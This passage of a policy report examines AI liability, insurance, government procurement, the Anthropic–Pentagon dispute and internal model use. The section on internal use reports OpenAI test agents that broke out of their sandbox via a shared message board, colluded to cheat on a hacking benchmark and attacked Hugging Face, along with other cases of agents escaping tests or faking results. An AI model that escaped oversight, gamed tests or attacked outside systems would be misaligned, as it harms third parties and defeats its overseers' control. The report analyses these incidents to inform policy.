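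According to reddogsecurity, OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in February 2026, but decided not to tell the authorities. If a court made developers liable for ignoring warning signs of violence, they would have a reason to report more threats. They might also monitor less, since a company that never reads its records can't be accused of ignoring them. The law could avoid this by also requiring reasonable monitoring.

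### Why Section 230 may not protect generated text

Websites have a defence that AI developers may lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a diner posts a false claim that a chef poisoned him, the chef can generally sue the diner but not the review site.

If a chatbot invents the same claim, its developer will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided it. Section 230 treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and the developer built the model that generated the words. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that, for this reason, Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content.

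Developers can reply that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to a user's request. This argument is most convincing when a chatbot closely summarises a web page, as a search engine does, and much less convincing when the model makes something up. Character Technologies didn't use Section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed, but OpenAI included it among its defences against the Raines.

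Even a broad reading of Section 230 wouldn't settle every case. Some claims concern a product's design, such as a lack of age checks, rather than published content. The law is also a poor fit for agents. When the wholesaler's agent cancelled those orders, the cancellations themselves harmed the supplier, and it would make little difference who had provided the information.

### Proposals to shift costs back

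The most direct proposal is for legislators to make developers pay for more of the harm their products cause. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would tighten the rules for AI agents and cyber risks but might relax them for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. This is sensible in principle, since a self-driving car that causes half as many accidents as a human driver is worth encouraging.

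Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should pay for the damage those systems cause, even if the developers were careful. The law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite because it is so dangerous. The article also acknowledges that this approach has limits, because a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible, and nobody could sue over human extinction.

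Legislators have been reluctant to go this far. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. LawAI notes that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, followed it with SB 53, which he described as more focused on transparency. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. But the European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, and its members had until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law. Only individuals can claim compensation under those rules, so the rules wouldn't help the supplier in the earlier example.

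Under Friedman's plan, leading developers would share the cost of a catastrophe according to a formula that might include computing power, the number of parameters in a model and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, a weakness Schwarcz and Wolff also found in cyber insurance. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share. Rewarding safety would also require reliable evidence about each company's precautions.

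Friedman hopes developers would collect this evidence themselves by monitoring one another and forming mutual insurance funds, as many of the largest US law firms have done. A fund could offer more cover to members that met higher standards. He would exempt agreements between developers on safety practices and audits from competition law. Developers have the necessary expertise, but they might agree on standards that suited them and kept newcomers out.

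Legislators could also require companies to carry insurance, as most US states do for drivers. This would be most useful for application companies and other small firms. If the wholesaler or the application company had carried $2 million of cover for its agent, the supplier would have been paid. The requirement would be much harder to apply to model developers. Requiring OpenAI to buy $10 billion of cover, when it could reportedly find only $300 million, might stop it from selling.

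The US nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with shared liability. Under the Price–Anderson Act, an operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor. This provides roughly $16 billion in total, and the law limits the operators' liability to that sum. The arrangement is a useful model for AI, but a regulator licenses and inspects every reactor, whereas nobody inspects AI developers so closely. A developer in another country might also refuse to contribute.

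Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should regulate AI before accidents happen, by requiring companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests. They present this as the alternative to liability and insurance, but these requirements could also make both work better. Insurers need data on accidents to set prices, and courts could use audit results to decide whether a company was careful enough. The US government waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, two decades after California's first law on data breaches.

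### The objection about innovation

OpenAI and other opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would slow innovation. Greater liability could make a developer delay a useful medical tool, because the company would have to compensate patients the tool harmed but would receive only part of the benefit to those it helped. Small companies would struggle most with legal costs. Publishers of open-weight models would have particular reason to worry, because they can't monitor how people use a model or withdraw it once others have copied it. If American developers released fewer open-weight models, they would leave more of the market to Chinese developers, as Gertz and Kilcrease fear.

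Supporters of liability can reply that somebody already pays for the damage, and that when victims pay, AI looks cheaper than it is. CSIS also argues that the shortage of insurance threatens to slow innovation and adoption. A bank might be more willing to use an AI agent if it knew the developer would cover certain losses, even if the agent cost a little more.

This reply works well for business customers choosing among well-funded suppliers, but less well for open-weight models, because a developer that earns nothing from a model can't raise its price to pay for insurance. Legislators could limit strict liability to the most dangerous capabilities, so that the publisher of a small translation model would face little risk of liability.

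## Government as customer and as security authority

If an AI disaster costs more than the responsible company can pay, taxpayers will probably cover much of the rest. This gives governments a reason, which private customers lack, to want safe AI. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore recommend that governments use their purchases to show developers that there is a market for it. But the department buying the AI may see a safeguard as an obstacle to its own work. In early 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. A few months later, it ordered the company to cut off foreign users because a safeguard seemed too weak.

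### The limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later got Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, drawing on emails, memos and sworn statements.

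At first the Pentagon behaved much like the cautious customer that Gertz and Kilcrease describe. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and tested each new Claude model before approving it. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, alter a model after deployment, or switch it off, so it might have learned of a violation from news reports.

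In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same product as either too dangerous to use or indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

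The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, also dropped Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still negotiating with Amodei by email, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

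### Who should decide on military use

The Pentagon's argument starts from democracy, in that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but neither chose Anthropic. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that authority over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Many people would approve of Anthropic's two limits, but another supplier might refuse to help with nuclear deterrence or with arms for an unpopular ally. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would need to know which model was inside each tool before using it.

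Allowing exceptions might not solve the problem. In a sworn statement, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be absurd if a missile were minutes away. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules.

Anthropic also had a practical argument, since a manufacturer may know better than its customer how a product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected how the models behaved, and that he wasn't questioning its military expertise. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law never addressed. For instance, an agency might combine millions of people's shopping, travel and location records, which would be lawful only because legislators hadn't foreseen it.

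The argument about reliability is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. A better model would make mass surveillance more worrying, although Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The main objection to surveillance is that it could be abused, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that elected officials should set the limits. But people can't easily vote against a secret programme, and like the victims of ransomware, they have no part in the sale.

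Both principles can hold if the government buys from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch. The dispute was over whether the government could also penalise Anthropic and make other companies stop using Claude.

### OpenAI's competing contract

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. By its published account, OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. The contract relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy to define those limits. OpenAI also kept control of its technical safeguards and supplied the models only through the cloud. In March, after criticism, it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

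Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he had just lost a customer to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge. A technical safeguard may protect people better than a promise that the supplier can't check. It is also more likely to interrupt an operation, which the Pentagon said it feared Claude would do. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's terms, which suggests that it cared less about removing every safeguard than about having the final say on what was allowed.

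Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Competition among several acceptable suppliers helps a customer get rid of a safeguard it dislikes.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
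| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires bad intent | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The government can't enforce this designation | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain |

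Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. The timing convinced her that the real motive was retaliation. The Pentagon had worked under the limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

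Two of the three appeals judges sided with the Pentagon. They asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at another agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. The judges accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. They also concluded that Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic did nothing further to the model, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

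Lin viewed similar evidence differently. The researchers were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned one use of Claude during an operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object.

A model trained not to discuss anthrax might refuse to help an army doctor treat it. But other companies' models can refuse requests too, so excluding Claude reduces this danger only if its replacement refuses less. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, a description that also applies to Claude's competitors. The ruling therefore establishes that the Pentagon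 may exclude Claude, without showing that this makes the Pentagon's systems safer.

The ruling makes it riskier for other developers to set limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A small company that depends on military contracts might drop a reasonable safeguard to avoid a dispute.

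On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not answered the request by the end of November.

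Anthropic therefore entered December with one designation blocked and the other in force. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. These restrictions go further than the two limits in Lin's account, perhaps because Michael was also thinking of contractors on ordinary commercial terms.

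Officials have continued to want Anthropic's technology. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. A capable model evidently gives its developer some protection, even from a customer that objects to the developer's terms.

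### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the order to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries could exploit.

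Anthropic shut down both models for all users to avoid difficulties in complying. An AI company may know which bank is its customer, but it seldom knows the nationality of the bank employee using the model.

Private customers have little reason to pay for protection against jailbreaks, but the government demanded it, as the theory about catastrophic harm predicts. It used export controls and did not threaten to buy a competitor's model. Its demand came from its responsibility for security and had little to do with its role as a customer.

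The Commerce Department's order is also compatible with the Pentagon's demands. A government can want unrestricted AI for itself and strict limits on everyone else, especially its enemies. It may therefore care much more about preventing misuse by foreigners or criminals than misuse by its own agencies.

The shutdown lasted 18 days, until about the end of June. During that time, Trump said after a G7 meeting with technology companies that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The White House and Anthropic also began working on a framework for judging how serious a flaw in an AI model is. That framework would have been more useful before the order, because testers find jailbreaks in most models and a developer needs to know which ones could close its business.

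Anthropic's revenue figures imply that it earned roughly $2.3 billion in an average 18-day period that quarter. If the two new models would have brought in a tenth of that, the shutdown put about $230 million at risk, more than the Pentagon had offered over two years. The actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers could use an older Claude model instead.

The order gave other developers a good reason to look harder for jailbreaks before a launch, but also a reason to keep quiet about any they found afterwards. A developer that reports a flaw and then loses its product for weeks is worse off than one that quietly fixes it, but other companies can't learn from a flaw that goes unreported. Officials could reduce this problem by promising developers a short period to repair flaws they report themselves.

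Developers also have an incentive to stay close to the government. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting them to let officials examine certain models before any other outsider. Participation is voluntary, and the capability threshold for including a model is classified. RUSI thinks giving officials early access could help a developer win government contracts. It could also help officials find a dangerous flaw before the public can exploit it. But companies can't design a product to meet a standard they aren't allowed to see, and RUSI worries that each will have to negotiate its own terms. A developer with political connections might then get more lenient treatment than one with better safeguards.

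The order worked because Anthropic could switch its models off, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do. Officials who want to control such a model must act before its release, when they know least about how people will misuse it.

### How much governments spend

Government contracts supply less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to its prospectus. The full $200 million allowed under its Pentagon agreement would equal little more than one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling in 2025, which for OpenAI is about two days' revenue. Some application companies rely far more on government customers. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and businesses, earned 55 percent of its revenue from them in 2024.

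Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for some AI products. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and that agencies would later pay full price.

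When a supplier charges an agency only a dollar, the agency can't put much financial pressure on it by threatening to stop paying. But if every supplier offers a similar discount, the agency can choose the safest product without worrying about its budget.

The government's influence over contractors is much greater. Anthropic told the court that the ban could cost it at least half its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic had an interest in making the damage sound large, and its revenue kept growing after Lin suspended the ban in March. Even so, the threatened loss was many times the value of the government's own contracts.

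### What federal buyers must ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget writes the main AI purchasing rules for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memoranda require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact if, for example, an agency relies on it to decide who receives a benefit. Contracts must also bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without permission, and make it easier for agencies to change suppliers.

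Cloud services usually need authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's standard security review. Claude received authorisation at the "High" level in June 2025. A further memorandum from December 2025 requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also ask suppliers for information such as their acceptable use policies and model cards.

These rules mainly protect the government's data, its budget and the people its decisions affect. That is more than most private buyers ask for, because it covers people outside the sale, such as someone wrongly denied a benefit. But a model could meet most of the requirements and still readily help another customer write ransomware. The rules on high-impact AI also exclude national security systems, where a mistake may be most dangerous.

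The government has been asking for fewer limits on how it may use AI. Hegseth's January memo covers military contracts, and in March 2026 the GSA proposed a clause that would let civilian agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose. Under such a clause, an agency could still set strict rules for itself, but it could also relax them without asking the supplier.

### Can public buyers change a private market?

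A small customer can influence a market if others copy it. The best-known evidence is *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel 2014), a study of California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly design. The rules didn't apply to private developers.

Simcoe and Toffel compared these cities with similar cities without such a policy. In the cities with the policy, private developers adopted the standard more often, and more local building professionals became qualified to work with it. A likely explanation is that developers had been waiting for architects who knew the standard, while architects had been waiting for clients who wanted it. The city gave architects a reason to learn it, and private developers could then hire them.

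Cities with green policies may have residents and developers who already prefer green buildings. Simcoe and Toffel tried to account for this by matching similar cities, following them over time and using other statistical methods. These methods can't completely rule out hidden differences between cities, but together they make it more plausible that the policies had a real effect.

Federal security reviews could benefit private buyers too. A developer that improves its access controls and records to satisfy FedRAMP can offer the same features to a bank at little extra cost. Agencies could also require independent tests of how often hidden instructions hijack an AI agent, which would help private buyers compare products.

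The comparison with LEED fits protection against misuse less well. A property developer that adopts LEED can save energy and show tenants a certificate, but a law firm that buys an AI model gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from using the model in a cyberattack. AI also has no certificate as well known as LEED. Most of the necessary expertise is inside a few AI companies, whereas LEED expertise is spread among thousands of local architects. Governments also buy special versions such as Claude Gov, so an improvement made for them may never reach the commercial product.

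Private companies can also copy a government's dislike of safeguards. The company that replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration was reacting to the government's preferences, though nobody had shown that the replacement was safer. Government purchasing can change what private firms buy, but it makes AI safer only if the government asks for safety.

### Sovereign AI

Foreign governments share the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could disable a system they depend on. The June shutdown showed them that Washington could also cut off an advanced model overnight, even for allies. Sovereign AI, or local control over models and infrastructure, is meant to prevent this.

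RUSI describes several such projects. British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plan to help design a "fully sovereign" national model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to expand Europe's AI infrastructure. Latin America has Latam-GPT, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Few of these countries can be fully independent. Singapore, for example, can keep running its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba does, but may still want Alibaba's next model.

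These governments are buying continuity and control, which improve security but don't make a model hard to misuse. A hospital system that runs on a local model can keep working during a dispute with Washington, but criminals may find its model easier to hijack than the American one it replaced. A state that owns its model also has no outside supplier to object if it uses AI for mass surveillance. This may matter little in a democracy with strong courts, but sovereign AI could remove one of the few limits on a repressive government.

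Sovereign AI also complicates the US aim of spreading American technology. Gertz and Kilcrease want Washington to make access to US technology depend on alignment with US security interests, and to attach basic safety conditions when it approves AI infrastructure. This could bring safeguards to countries whose governments wouldn't otherwise ask for them. But each time Washington uses access as leverage, other countries gain another reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

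Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services there. Anthropic's experience suggests that a lawsuit can get such an order suspended, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent harm. Judge Lin suspended the ban on Claude 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is fast for a court, but a similar delay could leave a hospital without its software for more than two weeks.

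## AI that developers use inside their own companies

Purchasing rules don't cover a model that its developer never sells. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they test new models before deciding whether to release them. No outside customer compares these models with a competitor's or cancels a subscription when they act in unintended ways.

A developer that uses its own model should know more about it than an outside buyer could, and it suffers directly if the model deletes its files or corrupts its research. In Oi's theory, buyers pay for safety under similar conditions. But these conditions give the developer no reason to protect outsiders, and one department of a large company may not know what another has seen.

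### Why developers want to use their best models themselves

In 2019 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. His plan was to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn investors a return. Gertz and Kilcrease think a company could still try something similar. A developer whose model was good at picking shares, for example, might earn more by trading on its advice than by selling access to it.

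The more immediate use is building the next model, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan. Anthropic let outside researchers from METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the increase, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Progress may be slower on the vaguer parts of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

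If a developer's progress doubles in speed over a year, a six-week delay sets it back as much as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. The delay also postpones the model's use in developing its successors. Developers therefore have a growing reason to start using new models internally as soon as they can, perhaps before finishing the checks they would run before a public launch. Haste is a risk to the company too, because a misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its faults.

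Keeping a model in-house makes deliberate misuse less likely. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and a ransomware gang can't subscribe to a model that isn't on sale, though it could try to steal one. But limiting the number of human users doesn't limit the number of AI agents they run, and the problem in July 2026 came from the agents.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

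In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. One of them was responsible for most of the July attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test.

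Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat and that 700 joined the attack. They gained nothing, because most already had the answer they needed. They had read online about a stricter scoring method and wrongly believed that OpenAI was using it.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some models for increasingly elaborate cheating. The test also gave the agents no good way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part.

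OpenAI's customers had better protection than Hugging Face did. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running during the original tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

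This is strong evidence for Gertz and Kilcrease's fear that companies will protect a model less if they don't plan to release it. Switching off some safeguards made sense, because a test of a model's abilities is of little use if the model refuses the tasks. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, which would not have made the agents less capable.

OpenAI also had warnings that a careful buyer would have wanted, but they didn't reach the people who needed them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team unintentionally cleared the message board while repairing the service. The managers in charge didn't know how the agents had been using the board, so tests resumed and the agents soon built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks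 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Ordinary internal use differs from testing because an engineer who asks an agent to repair a program has no reason to want weaker safeguards. Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work. Ordinary use can still go wrong, and OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model acted against instructions. The company was protecting its own work, so its commercial interest aligned with the public's.

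Developers could avoid accidents like July's by testing less, but they would then know less about the models they were about to sell. The public benefits when a company discovers before criminals do that a model is good at hacking. The public would benefit more if the company paid for any damage the tests caused.

### What Hugging Face lost and what OpenAI paid

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained access details for the company's internal messaging and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

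Other companies' safeguards made the investigation harder. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to process the attackers' code because they couldn't tell an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for research into cyber defences. OpenAI earned more than that in an average day of the third quarter, and supplying the computing power would have cost it less than $100 million. The research would have helped many companies besides Hugging Face, so the computing power wouldn't have been compensation in the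 usual sense.

OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. In early August, Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). No payment appears to have become public since.

Delangue also said that cooperation mattered more than confrontation, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers. A victim with a promising claim may therefore never bring it, which weakens liability as an incentive even when the developer could afford to pay.

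OpenAI also had costs, which it describes as significant but does not quantify. It locked away the research model, delayed training, moved staff to safety and security work, and strengthened its research systems. Much of this work also protects OpenAI, whose agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, but none of it compensates Hugging Face.

OpenAI's paying customers lost almost nothing, because the incident didn't affect their data or the products they used. A company that relied on ChatGPT could worry about OpenAI's competence after the attack, but it had no damage to complain about. If customers had been the only source of pressure, OpenAI might have had less reason to change.

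### The investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI hired outside advisers to check its technical findings, and let two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for the non-profit Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. The three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report identifies some redactions and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

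The investigators had much better access than the public usually gets, but OpenAI still decided what they would study. It defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, although its agents had been misusing the shared service since May. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) mentions other attacks that came to light later, including one in May on RubyGems, which distributes software, and others on Australian government websites. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to run the models involved and study their training data.

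Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that also sought an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

In September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. It wants a court to forbid the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. A California law, AB 316, may help its case because it prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The non-profit isn't asking for damages, and Hugging Face isn't a party, so a victory wouldn't compensate anyone for the July attack.

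California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders against OpenAI, the return of any money the company gained unfairly, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

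The state's complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 of these occasions as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. OpenAI earned that much in less than three minutes in the third quarter. Even if the court counted each of the 700 agents in the July attack separately, the penalty would be only $1.75 million. Court orders restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. No court has yet decided whether the company broke the law.

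### What companies must disclose about models they don't sell

OpenAI wasn't the only developer whose models attacked outsiders during tests. The table shows how four such cases became public. It draws partly on a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Who was attacked | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, among others | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 21 July |
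| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | One company | Meta attributed the attack, reported on 5 August, to a misconfigured test |
| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic's tests had also been misconfigured. Because Anthropic didn't name the three organisations, outsiders can't tell how much they lost or whether it compensated them. Customers would struggle to use this record to compare developers, because the company that reports the most incidents may just have looked hardest for them. METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI alone reported about twice as many incidents to California, though the two counts use different definitions.

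California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law requires a separate report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others, so OpenAI didn't need to publish one for the research model behind the July attack.

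Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve actual deaths or injuries, or a catastrophe causing more than $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face was much less serious. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and hadn't asked them to escape, so lawyers could argue about whether that part applied.

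SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model without customers or potential victims finding out. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to give details, and it keeps information that could help attackers out of public view.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

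In the European Union, most duties depend on a company putting a model on the market. The AI Act excludes models used only for research and development before launch. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the act. The code asks them to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A company preparing a model for European customers may therefore have duties before the model goes on sale, but a research model that never leaves the company might not trigger any.

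Gertz and Kilcrease want governments to require developers to disclose more about severe risks from internal models, whether to officials, investors or the public, depending on the danger. They suggest using the filings that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which now include Anthropic's. But those filings cover what matters to investors, and a test that ruined a small business might make no noticeable difference to a company worth nearly $2 trillion.

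### Does honesty cost a developer money?

A developer may prefer to keep quiet about an accident, as it may about a jailbreak found after a launch. If reporting the accident would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, the company has a commercial incentive not to report it.

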